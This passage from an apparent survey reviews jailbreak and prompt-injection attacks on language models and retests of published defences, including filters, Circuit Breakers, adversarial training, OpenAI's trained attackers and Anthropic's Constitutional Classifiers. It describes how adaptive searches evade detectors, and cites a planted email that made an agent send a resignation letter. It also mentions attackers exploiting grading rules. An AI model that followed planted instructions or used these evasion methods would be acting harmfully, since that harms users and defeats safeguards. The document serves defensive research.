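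A company that keeps its weights secret can also limit queries and suspend accounts, but an attacker can do much of the preparation on other models, where the company can't see it. Experiments by Angell and colleagues suggest that an attacker can train a better stand-in for a model on its answers to harmless questions, which a filter for harmful requests wouldn't catch. A company that publishes a small model trained on its large model's replies may be providing such a stand-in itself.

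## Retests of published defences with attackers who adapt

Several published defences stopped nearly every attack their developers tried, then failed almost completely when other researchers designed attacks specifically against them. A defence usually reacts to a feature that known attacks share, such as unusual text, an exact sequence of tokens or a familiar phrase. If an attack can work without that feature, an attacker who knows the defence can search for one that lacks it.

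Suppose the cheese shop collects 100 prompts that have made its chatbot write poems, notices that all of them mention a "creative exercise", and blocks that phrase. The success rate on its list falls from 100% to zero. A customer who gets a refusal can still get a poem by rewording the prompt, but the shop would not discover this by testing only the prompts on its list.

### The first defences against searched suffixes

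About five weeks after GCG appeared, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested several simple defences against it in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. One was a filter that used perplexity to detect improbable text. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability a language model gives each token. It is 10 if every token has a probability of 0.1, and 10,000 if every token has a probability of 0.0001.

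The researchers set the perplexity threshold just high enough to let through a set of plainly worded harmful requests, so that only the suffix could trigger the filter. The filter caught nearly every GCG suffix on all five models they tested. But a long prompt can hide a short suffix. A prompt with 40 ordinary tokens, each with probability 0.1, and 10 strange ones, each with probability 0.0001, has a perplexity of only about 40. The researchers therefore also tried a version that checks ten tokens at a time, since a window containing only the suffix still has a perplexity of 10,000.

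The windowed filter flagged about 9% of ordinary instructions, and 16% on one model. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, the filter would flag almost 900 ordinary prompts for every attack it caught. Jain and colleagues thought that refusing so many requests would be unworkable, but that a system could pass flagged prompts to another defence.

They also let the attacker adapt, by having GCG lower a combined loss:

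(1 − α) × loss on the target text + α × loss for improbable text

With α at 0.1, the suffixes nearly always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed filter. With a larger α, the suffixes worked no better than no suffix. Shorter suffixes did somewhat better, though the windowed filter still caught about two-thirds of them. GCG had difficulty finding text that was both fluent and effective.

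The second defence was paraphrasing, in which another language model rewrites each prompt before the chatbot reads it. The rewrite usually keeps the request for a cheese poem and drops the string of fragments after it. On Vicuna, this cut GCG's success rate from 79% to 5%, the same as for requests with no suffix. But the quality of replies to ordinary prompts fell by 10% to 15%, partly because the paraphraser sometimes answered a prompt instead of rewording it. The researchers then used an open model as the paraphraser and found an input that made it reproduce a ten-token adversarial string exactly. This would be harder for an attacker who can't see the paraphraser's weights.

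A milder defence splits tokens into smaller pieces, so that "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". This cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 52%. But it also raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from 6% to 11%, apparently because the model had learned to refuse requests only when they were split into tokens in the usual way.

Adversarial training did worst. A single GCG attack can take hours, so the researchers couldn't generate new ones throughout training and used prompts written by people instead. This training lowered the success rate of plain harmful requests from 95% to 89%, and that of requests with a GCG suffix only from 96% to 95%. When the researchers also trained the model away from specific harmful replies, it began repeating the same word in reply to almost every prompt.

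Filters and paraphrasing did better than similar defences for images, where an attacker can usually satisfy two goals at once by following the gradient. Jain and colleagues left open whether better search algorithms for text would remove this advantage.

### Searches that reward fluent text

Perplexity filters, which block text that a language model assigns low probability, protect much less against later searches. In a comparison in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025), a perplexity filter stopped three older searches completely, but a fourth, which rewarded fluent text, still succeeded 26% of the time. *FLRT* (2024) reports that a search can find text that has low perplexity but reads as nonsense to a person.

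A defender can have a language model rate how readable a text is. In *Adversarial Decoding* (2024), this check made fewer mistakes on real documents than a perplexity filter, but it lost that advantage once a search targeted it as well. Filtering the chatbot's reply has the advantage that it doesn't depend on the style of the prompt. The reply filter tested in *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) blocked 52% to 56% of attacks, whichever method had produced the suffix.

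### Circuit Breakers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced a defence that acts inside the model, training it to lapse into meaningless text when it would otherwise produce harmful content. The developers included a demanding test in which the attacker adjusts the lists of numbers that represent the input, without having to turn them back into real tokens. This attack succeeded 15.7% of the time on a Mistral model and 9.6% on Llama 3.

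In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) suspected that these rates were too low, because attackers with complete freedom over the input had always succeeded in other areas of machine learning. They changed how the search took its steps and started it from a sentence instead of a row of x's, which raised the success rates to 57.2% and 51.7%. They then generated 20 replies to each request, one after every five steps of the search, and counted the attack as successful if any reply was harmful. With this change, the attack succeeded on every request to both models.

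The same attack also succeeded every time on three models without the defence. Schwinn and Geisler note that the attack is unrealistic against closed models because it needs the weights and produces inputs that nobody could type. They recommend it mainly as a check on evaluations. The defence's developers had published their code and helped with the retest.

The result did not show whether ordinary text could defeat Circuit Breakers. In October 2025, as part of a much larger retest, a language model trained specifically to attack this defence reached a 100% success rate. GCG had no success against the defence in the 2026 comparison by Limbach and colleagues.

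### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks bypassed all twelve defences, most of them more than 90% of the time.

The researchers used gradient search on only one defence and relied mainly on three other kinds of attack. For reinforcement learning, they gave an attacking model the part of each paper that explains how the defence works. In each of 32 separate sessions per case, the model wrote an input, received the reply and a score, and revised the input over five rounds. Their evolutionary search used one language model to write eight new candidates at a time and another to score the results from 1 to 10, with a limit of 800 queries. The third kind of attack came from people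 in a contest.

Most of the prompt-injection defences were tested in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an assistant reads messages and uses tools. The attacker plants text meant to make the assistant take an action the user never requested, such as sending an email. The table gives percentages for seven defences that a developer can add to an existing model. The attack columns cover 80 scenarios, and the last column shows the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed.

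| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 75 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 47 | 75 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 69 | 73 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 81 | 39 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 49 | 39 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 75 | 72 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 56 | 59 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 71 | 58 |

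The fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so any defence added to that model would have scored perfectly on the static test. The search broke the unprotected model in 75% of scenarios. On Gemini, successful searches typically needed between 13 and 46 queries, depending on the defence.

The other five results were similar. The reported attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign was 2% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and the search raised it to 96%. The trained attacker succeeded in every case against StruQ, an earlier defence that separates instructions from data, and against Data Sentinel, which checks documents for injections. The two defences aimed at jailbreaks also failed. These were Circuit Breakers and RPO, which adds protective text to the prompt.

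Some defences lowered the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini, the stronger model. Spotlighting cut it from 75% to 47%, and PIGuard cut it to 49%. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise these rates too, but they didn't test this.

### Why the defences failed

Nasr and colleagues sort the defences into four groups. One group, which includes Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching and RPO, changes only the prompt. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text, and sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. Both leave the model to decide which instructions to follow, so a search only has to find wording that the model follows despite the extra instructions. On most models, the researchers found little or no gain in robustness over the model alone.

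Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign retrain the model on a fixed collection of examples. In one Meta-SecAlign example, a user asks for a recipe, and the accompanying data contains the word "omelette" followed by a planted question about the origins of yoga. Training rewards the model for giving the recipe and ignoring the question. Chen and colleagues found that when the planted instruction always came last in the training examples, the model learned to ignore whatever came last, including real requests from users. That model completed 15.5% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 84.5% after they varied the position.

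They could correct that shortcut because it made the model worse at ordinary work, but a shortcut that matters only under attack is harder to notice. Nasr and colleagues compare these defences with early adversarial training for image models, which also failed when it used attacks prepared in advance. They propose searching for new attacks during training.

Protect AI, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Model Armor are detectors, separate models that flag suspicious text. Detectors are neural networks too, and an attacker can search for text that gets past both the detector and the main model. Many of the successful inputs looked like routine office messages, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block genuine messages. Protect AI and PIGuard already cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74% to 39%. Combining several detectors didn't stop the search, though the researchers consider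 detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel has a model repeat a secret word while ignoring the document, and flags the document if the model fails. The trained attacker found text that passed this check but redefined the user's task, so that a model asked to judge the mood of a message sorted spam instead. MELON runs the assistant a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the assistant takes the same actions. On one model, the search attack had a success rate of 76% against MELON without information about how the defence worked, and 95% with it.

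The study left out defences that fix a plan before the assistant reads any untrusted text, because planted text can't change such a plan and the attacks would have failed in most scenarios. These defences suit only some tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a way to test these and other controls on an assistant's actions against attackers who know the rules, and describes the outcome as still unknown.

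Ordinary program code can also enforce a rule. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried to extract secrets from a chatbot under nine defence setups. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a program that checked each reply before delivery let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. However, secrets are unusually easy for a program to recognise, and no such program could reliably recognise bad medical advice.

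### People against algorithms

More than 500 people entered the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes. They wrote injections for AgentDojo scenarios and could watch the assistant's reasoning and actions after each attempt. The evolutionary search had attacked 29 of the same scenarios and succeeded in 69% of them within 800 queries. In each scenario, at least one contestant succeeded.

That comparison is between one run of the search and hundreds of people. A fairer comparison is with the three contestants who tried all 29 scenarios. The best contestant succeeded in 75% of them, slightly more than the search, which beat the other two. Nasr and colleagues think that running the search several times from different starting points would improve its result considerably. But the contestants didn't put equal effort into every scenario.

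People in the contest broke every defence they faced with text they wrote themselves, which weakens the claim that only an algorithm can find inputs that defeat a defence. The claim still holds for unreadable suffixes, which nobody would think of, but blocking all unreadable strings would not have stopped these attacks. The automated search also produced ordinary language, and the researchers noticed no completely new strategy in its output.

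For the same reason, the contest provides little evidence about how people compare with GCG. The search used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to imitate a human attacker, and much stronger models have appeared since. The search's main advantage in 2025 was that a developer could run it on thousands of cases without recruiting anyone.

### Why evaluation is harder than for images

An attack on an image classifier is clearly defined. The picture has a correct label, the attacker may change each pixel by a small fixed amount, and the attack succeeds if the classifier's label changes. Two position papers from February 2025 argue that research on language models has no fixed equivalent of the correct label, the limit on changes or the test for success.

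Rando and colleagues point out that "harmful" has no formal definition. It is also unclear which attacks should count. An attacker who asks a chatbot to repeat a harmful text gets harmful output, but learns nothing and finds no new weakness. Schwinn and colleagues add that developers train their models to follow different rules. Some tests count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, although some models were never trained to avoid it, so a low score may reflect a design choice rather than a weakness under attack.

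There is also no agreed limit on what the attacker may change. For images, a limit on pixel changes let researchers compare attacks fairly. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) proposes a limit on how improbable the text may be, and compares several attacks under it with equal computation. Such a limit makes the comparison fairer, but real attackers don't have to respect it.

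Image researchers also had standard attacks that reliably broke undefended models of any size. No text search is that reliable, and *Claudini* aims to fill this gap with attacks written by AI agents. Attack code is also often unavailable, which *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports makes it difficult to compare new attacks with earlier ones. One published attack that its researchers could run broke 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, while their own version broke 6 with only 25 queries per scenario.

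Closed models are also hard to retest, because companies change them without notice and often patch them against newly published attacks. A researcher who gets a lower attack success rate a month later may be testing a different system. Schwinn and colleagues propose that academic researchers work mainly on open models, measure one kind of harm at a time, and use shared leaderboards. This would make results easier to compare, but researchers would learn less about the products people use.

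### When the judge is wrong

Most jailbreak studies use a language model to judge whether a reply is harmful. Rando and colleagues describe how this can make attacks look more or less successful than they are. Some judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. An attack that works on the chatbot may also cause the judge to misclassify a harmful reply as safe. If a defence filters replies with a model similar to the judge, it removes exactly the replies the judge would have marked as harmful, so it scores very well whether or not it works.

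*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measures how large these errors can be. The researchers attacked four open models with five methods and collected replies that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. People labelled 6,642 of these replies and agreed with the judge in only about 22% of cases. On a selection that was half harmful and half harmless, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Taking a vote among the judges didn't solve the problem, because they were not reliably right even when they agreed.

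The sample left out every reply the original judge had considered safe, including most plain refusals, which are easy to classify. These figures therefore don't show that judges are wrong about half of all replies. But a success rate counts only flagged replies, so errors among them matter most.

Attacks that make many attempts benefit most from a judge's false alarms. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, and the chatbot gives 1,000 harmless replies to different versions of a request. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%, and a study that stops at the first flagged reply would record a jailbreak. In one comparison, best-of-N looked like the strongest attack before the researchers corrected for such errors and was the weakest afterwards. Hughes and colleagues avoided this problem in their own study of best-of-N because they checked flagged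 replies by hand.

Collecting several flagged replies per request also helps. If each reply has an independent 22% chance of being truly harmful, there is a 92% chance that at least one in ten is.

Judging errors affect some results in the twelve-defence study more than others. In AgentDojo, a program checks whether the assistant took the forbidden action, so there is little room for dispute. For Circuit Breakers, the trained attacker's score came partly from an automated judge of harmfulness, so the 100% attack success rate may include replies that only the judge considered harmful. Nasr and colleagues warn that automated judges can be unreliable, and they saw their attacker exploit a scoring rule in another test.

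### Replies from developers and later tests

In the September 2026 version of the Meta-SecAlign paper, Chen and colleagues cite the retest and accept that their model "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks". They present it as one layer of protection, to be combined with detectors and limits on what an assistant may do. It offers some protection even against a gradient search, since GCG succeeded on 98.1% of documents without the defence and 47.1% with it.

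Their earlier figures also show how widely the meaning of "adaptive" can vary. For the smaller version, with 8 billion weights, Meta reported a success rate of 0.5% for an "adaptive" attack on a standard set of documents. Chen and colleagues later reached 20.7% on the same set with GCG.

*RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence against prompt injection, claims protection only against fixed attacks. Its own adaptive attack never succeeded, but the paper does not treat this as evidence of robustness, because the attack had no signal showing which candidate inputs were better.

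Newer comparisons confirm that adapting helps attackers, though how much it helps varies. Zhan and colleagues bypassed eight injection defences more than half the time in a 2025 study, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026). *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that adaptation raised the average success rate against existing defences from 21.7% to 41.8% on one small model, and by 11.5 percentage points on another. *PIArena* (2026) reports higher success rates for adaptive attacks against nearly all the defences it tested. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li found success rates of 0% to 1% when they counted only the attacker's first attempt, before it had seen any reply.

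*Beyond Pattern Matching* argues for combining detectors that rely on unrelated signals, because an attacker must then evade all of them at once. That should make each attack harder to find, but combined detectors failed in the twelve-defence study, which suggests that the added difficulty may not be enough to stop attackers.

### What attackers in these tests can do that others can't

Attackers in the retests had advantages that many real ones lack. Nasr and colleagues deliberately spent heavily, and reinforcement learning takes many conversations with the defended system. Their search received the detectors' confidence scores, and the contestants could watch the assistant work. Someone who plants text in a stranger's inbox may see none of this, and repeated failures could alert the owner. An attacker can partly avoid these problems by practising on a private copy of the same assistant.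 Most successful searches needed so few queries that cost would deter few people.

AgentDojo's scenarios are also simpler than real workplaces, and the attacker could refine its text for one exact situation, which is easier than writing a message that works whatever the user requests. The researchers chose attacks and scoring rules separately for each defence, as a determined attacker would. Rates of 100% for one defence and 71% for another therefore don't show which would better resist the same attacker.

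The attacker's budget can change the result as much as the defence does. In November 2026, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* used Gemini 4 Argon to attack current models. Attacks on the most robust model, which was also Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded 13% of the time when the attacker could make 150 queries and 34% of the time at the largest budget.

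## Trials of defences built to withstand search

Most of the defences that failed on retest targeted attacks their developers already knew. Other developers assume that attackers will search for new ones. They run the search themselves and train the model on what it finds, or they set limits around the model that hold even when an adversarial input works. All of these measures have drawbacks, such as extra computation, refusals of ordinary requests or the loss of some of the model's abilities.

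### Adversarial training with the search inside the loop

In adversarial training, the developer searches for an attack on the model, trains the model to withstand it, and searches again. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, write the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of the average over requests x of [ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ; θ) ]

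Here θ stands for the model's weights, δ for the attacker's change to a request, and Δ for the set of changes the attacker may make. The loss L is high when the model misbehaves, so the attacker tries to raise it. GCG instead lowers the loss on its target text. The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the worst change to each request. The outer minimum is training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those worst cases.

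Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, give a version for chatbots, in which the loss on an attacked prompt is:

−ln p(refusal) − ln(1 − p(unwanted reply))

Suppose the search finds an input that gives the cheese chatbot a 60% chance of writing the poem and a 30% chance of refusing. The loss is −ln 0.3 − ln 0.4, or 2.1. Training changes the weights until the same input produces the poem 10% of the time and a refusal 85% of the time, which lowers the loss to 0.27. The search then starts again, because a different input may now work better. The full objective also includes ordinary questions with their correct answers. Without them, the model could reach a low loss by refusing everything.

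The inner search makes adversarial training slow for text. GCG takes roughly an hour to find each suffix on a mid-sized model, so 10,000 training examples would take one processor about 14 months. The weights also change during training, so suffixes found at the start may no longer work by the end.

Training can also use attacks that nobody could type. The search for these attacks shifts the tokens' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them in the model. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) cites several earlier projects that trained models on such shifts. The search follows the gradient, shrinks any shift larger than a set limit ε back to that limit, and never has to convert the result back into real tokens.

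The same method works on the activations in deeper layers. In one set-up in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), the search takes 16 gradient steps and changes the embeddings and the activations at layers 8, 16 and 24. This takes about as much computation as 48 forward passes, while a standard GCG run makes 256,000 exact checks.

Training a model to resist shifts in the numbers that represent its tokens may also protect it against text attacks, because replacing a token shifts those numbers too. A model that resists every shift up to a given size also resists every token swap within that size. Fu and Wang prove a related result for a much simpler model that solves regression problems. Their upper limit on its error under attack falls as the shifts used in training grow. The limit also depends on how evenly the embedding table stretches its inputs in different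 directions, so they added a penalty for uneven stretching. In tests on six language models and six attacks, the penalty gave a better balance between robustness and usefulness.

### Gaps in what the training covers

Models trained this way can resist an optimised suffix and still comply when someone translates the request or puts it in the past tense. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the choice of training prompts. Shifting embeddings exposes the model to inputs close to each training prompt, but a few hundred or a few thousand prompts can't represent everything people might type.

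Their remedy uses a diffusion language model, which can start from a reply and fill in a prompt that might have led to it. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best on the target model. During training, they ran the usual embedding attack around each of these 1,600 prompts. They report that the trained model resisted attacks, including GCG, PAIR and best-of-N, considerably better than models trained with earlier methods.

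They also prove that the average loss on the generated prompts differs from the average loss on real ones by at most 2Mε, where M is the largest possible loss and ε measures how far the generator's prompts differ from real prompts that lead to the same replies. If M is 5 and ε is 0.1, the two averages differ by at most 1. Nobody can measure ε for everything people might type, so the theorem is mainly a reason to use a better generator. Attackers can use the same kind of generator, as Limbach and colleagues did against Circuit Breakers.

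*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that most training attacks push the model towards fixed harmful replies, so it trains against only a narrow range of misbehaviour. The paper's search looks for shifts in the model's activations that change its behaviour in many different ways, without aiming for a particular reply.

Training on one kind of attack also carries over poorly to others. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, showed this with models that rank search results or grade chatbot replies. Success is easy to define for such models because an irrelevant text should never outscore a relevant one. They trained the models on misspellings, token swaps, shifted embeddings and inserted sentences, separately and together. Combining these could protect better against an attack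 than training on that attack alone. It also made the models better at their ordinary work, whereas adversarial training has often made chatbots less useful. The searches ran for up to 512 steps with 256 candidates each, and smaller searches made the models look more robust than they were.

### Attackers that developers train themselves

A developer can also train a language model to write the attacks. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to write prompt injections against the agent in Atlas, a browser in which ChatGPT can open pages, click and type for the user. While it reasons, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the agent on material containing the draft and returns the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise and retest the draft several times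 before submitting a final version.

OpenAI doesn't show the agent's full reasoning to outsiders, so its own attacker has an advantage over outside attackers. In the mango example, if the weather report mentions only rain, the attack seems to have failed completely. But the assistant's reasoning might show that it considered mentioning fruit and decided against it, and an attacker who could read that would learn that the attack had nearly worked.

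The attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks with tens or even hundreds of steps. In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. The user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, and the agent sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent against it, concentrating on the attacks that still succeed, and releases the new version. An update in December 2025 came from this cycle. OpenAI can also use the records of successful attacks to find where to improve monitoring and the agent's standing instructions, and can add techniques it sees real attackers use to the cycle.

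OpenAI didn't give the attacker's overall success rate before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much the retraining helped. It said the attacker found strategies that had not come up in its tests with people or in outside reports. It also expects that prompt injection, like online fraud, will probably never be fully solved.

OpenAI trains GPT-Red, the successor it described in July 2026, as an attacker at the same time as several defenders. In each round, the training program picks a task for the defender and a place where an outsider could plant text, such as a search result. GPT-Red tries out drafts on the defender and submits one. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender misbehaves. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's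 task, so it can't do well by refusing to work. Wallace and colleagues use a varied group of defenders because an attacker that faces only one may learn little beyond that model's quirks.

GPT-Red found working attacks on every earlier model in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. In scenarios from a contest held in late 2025, it found more attacks than the human contestants had. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, which the company calls its most robust model against prompt injection, though Wallace and colleagues add that robustness "remains far from solved". The training used about as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs, an amount few other developers could afford.

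A defender trained this way has learned from one attacker's methods, and outside attackers may use others. *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a smaller Microsoft project, reports that defenders trained in alternation with an attacker reached competitive levels of safety and stayed useful. But the attacker's prompts became less varied as training went on, which leaves a defender with fewer kinds of attack to learn from.

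### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's defence leaves the chat model as it is and adds classifiers trained to recognise dangerous exchanges. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a constitution, meaning a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. For the cheese shop, the list might forbid poems about cheese and permit cheese prices and poems about bread. A language model without safety training writes prompts and replies for every topic on the list. Other programs then translate and reword these and combine them with known jailbreak techniques, and a model also generates new attacks. The classifiers learn from all of this material. When a new danger appears, the developer can change the list and generate more training material.

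One classifier checks the prompt, and another checks the reply as the chat model generates it. After each token, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. A single token can raise this estimate enough for the system to stop the reply.

Anthropic tested a prototype through a bounty programme on HackerOne, a platform that pays people to find security flaws. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They had to find a universal jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gave. The top prize was $15,000, and Anthropic paid out $95,000.

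None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Under a stricter standard that required detail similar to an unguarded model's, no report answered more than five, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. One apparent success came from a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged a reply. Many of the best-scoring reports exploited the grading, for example with very long replies, and Sharma and colleagues think these replies were less useful than their scores suggest.

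They also argue that partial success is of little use to someone who needs many answers in a row. An attacker with a 60% chance of getting each detailed answer has about a 0.6% chance of getting ten in a row. This assumes that the answers are independent and that the attacker can't find a missing one elsewhere.

The prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, so it was unusable as a product. An improved version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, although the increase was larger for questions about chemistry. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot. In automated tests on kinds of jailbreak left out of the training data, the jailbreaks' success rate fell from 86% to below 5%. Participants in the bounty programme did not attack this version, so their 4,720 hours are evidence only for the prototype.

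### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could evade the older design because it evaluated the prompt and the reply separately. A reply can look harmless on its own but be harmful when read with the prompt. The researchers therefore trained a single classifier to evaluate the whole exchange, which made the safeguard about 50% more expensive.

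To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues put a linear probe in front of the full classifier. The probe multiplies each activation that the chat model has already computed by a learned weight and adds up the results. They calculate that a probe on one open model would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion. The probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to the full classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. This works better than combining two ordinary classifiers because the probe tends to make different mistakes from the classifier. The filtering theorem doesn't cover this system, because it assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals.

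Each of the probe's training examples carries one label for the whole exchange. The words "Ode to a" are harmless whether the next word is "Cheddar" or "nightingale", but ordinary training would teach the probe to give them intermediate harm scores. Cunningham and colleagues gave more weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so it could give the opening a low score and "Cheddar" a high one. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens to keep one odd word from triggering it.

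The table compares four systems in tests with human attackers. A serious failure is an attack that got the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Attempts | Serious failures | Failures per million attempts | Cost of the safeguard | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
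| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The new system clearly needs much less computation, but the evidence that it is more robust is weaker because there were so few failures. At the oldest system's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious failures on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The size of the fall in refusals depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own rebuilt version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

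Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a universal jailbreak. They found one serious failure, which took 30 hours to find. On the rebuilt older system, four attacks had obtained answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, using substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that relies mainly on manual work can therefore miss jailbreaks that a determined expert with a search program would find.

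These classifiers also have an easier task than a general filter would. They cover a narrow set of topics that few customers ask about, so a strict threshold inconveniences few of them. A classifier meant to catch every kind of bad advice would have to judge far more borderline exchanges.

### A layered defence under repeated attack

Smaller developers can build a cheaper version from prompts alone. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) combined two existing ideas in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*. Their system marks the user's text as data and follows it with a reminder of the safety rules. The model then rereads its reply without the conversation, and the system replaces the reply with a refusal if the model judges it harmful.

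An earlier design used a classifier to apply the protection only to prompts labelled risky. The classifier labelled 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and those 116 accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. The researchers removed the classifier and applied the protection to every prompt.

The defence faced two tests. The first, a static test, used one fixed prompt for each of the 300 requests. In the second, another language model made up to ten attempts at each request, revising its prompt after each failure. The table shows success rates in percent.

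| Defence | Qwen 2.5, fixed prompt | Qwen 2.5, ten attempts | Llama 3.1, fixed prompt | Llama 3.1, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 74.3 | 21.7 | 47.7 |
| Safety reminder | 23.3 | 60.3 | 8.0 | 16.3 |
| Spotlighting | 20.3 | 56.7 | 7.0 | 31.3 |
| Layered defence | 9.7 | 45.0 | 4.0 | 11.7 |

On Llama, spotlighting and the reminder did equally well in the static test, but spotlighting failed nearly twice as often after ten attempts. The layered defence did best on both models, though its lead over the reminder on Llama was small enough to be due to chance. If every request to Qwen had the same 9.7% chance of success per attempt, ten independent attempts would have succeeded on 64% of requests. The actual figure was 45%, probably because some requests are much harder than others.

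The attacker gained more from making extra attempts than from reading the replies. On a sample of 100 requests to Qwen with the layered defence, a fixed prompt succeeded on 11. The attacker succeeded on 41 when it learned only that each attempt had failed, and on 48 when it could read the replies. Making refusals less informative would therefore probably not help much.

Checking the reply contributed more to the defence than making a second change to the prompt did. Without the check, the fixed prompts would have succeeded on 18.3% of requests to Qwen, close to the 20.3% for spotlighting alone. The check works only if the model recognises harm in its own writing, which may explain why the defence worked much better on Llama.

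The defence's main drawback was that it made the models refuse more innocent requests. On safe prompts worded to look dangerous, wrongful refusals rose from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. These prompts are much harder to judge than ordinary traffic. The changes to the prompt caused most of the wrongful refusals, so a developer who used only the check on the reply might avoid many of them and keep much of the protection. That check needs one extra run of the model, which produces a single word.

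### Limits on queries and permissions

Some measures work without recognising adversarial inputs, and the simplest is a limit on queries. Under the layered defence on Qwen, an attacker would succeed on roughly 10% of requests with one attempt and 45% with ten. But a useful limit is hard to set, because some searches need fewer than 30 queries, and an ordinary user may send that many in an afternoon.

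A company can instead count only the prompts its classifiers block. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, every failed attempt triggers a block, and the company suspends an account after five blocks. An attacker then needs about 139 accounts for an even chance of at least one success, so the protection depends partly on how easily an attacker can open new accounts. Anthropic's 2025 bounty programme didn't include this protection, since participants could continue after several blocks.

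Search also creates recognisable traffic. A program that makes small changes to one prompt sends hundreds of nearly identical messages, while a person usually moves on to another subject. The attackers in the final 2026 classifier trial sent about 114 prompts per hour of work. Defenders who monitor the whole sequence of prompts can detect an attack even if each prompt seems harmless. This works less well against attackers who spread their queries over many accounts, and it detects almost nothing of a search run on another model whose results transfer to the monitored one.

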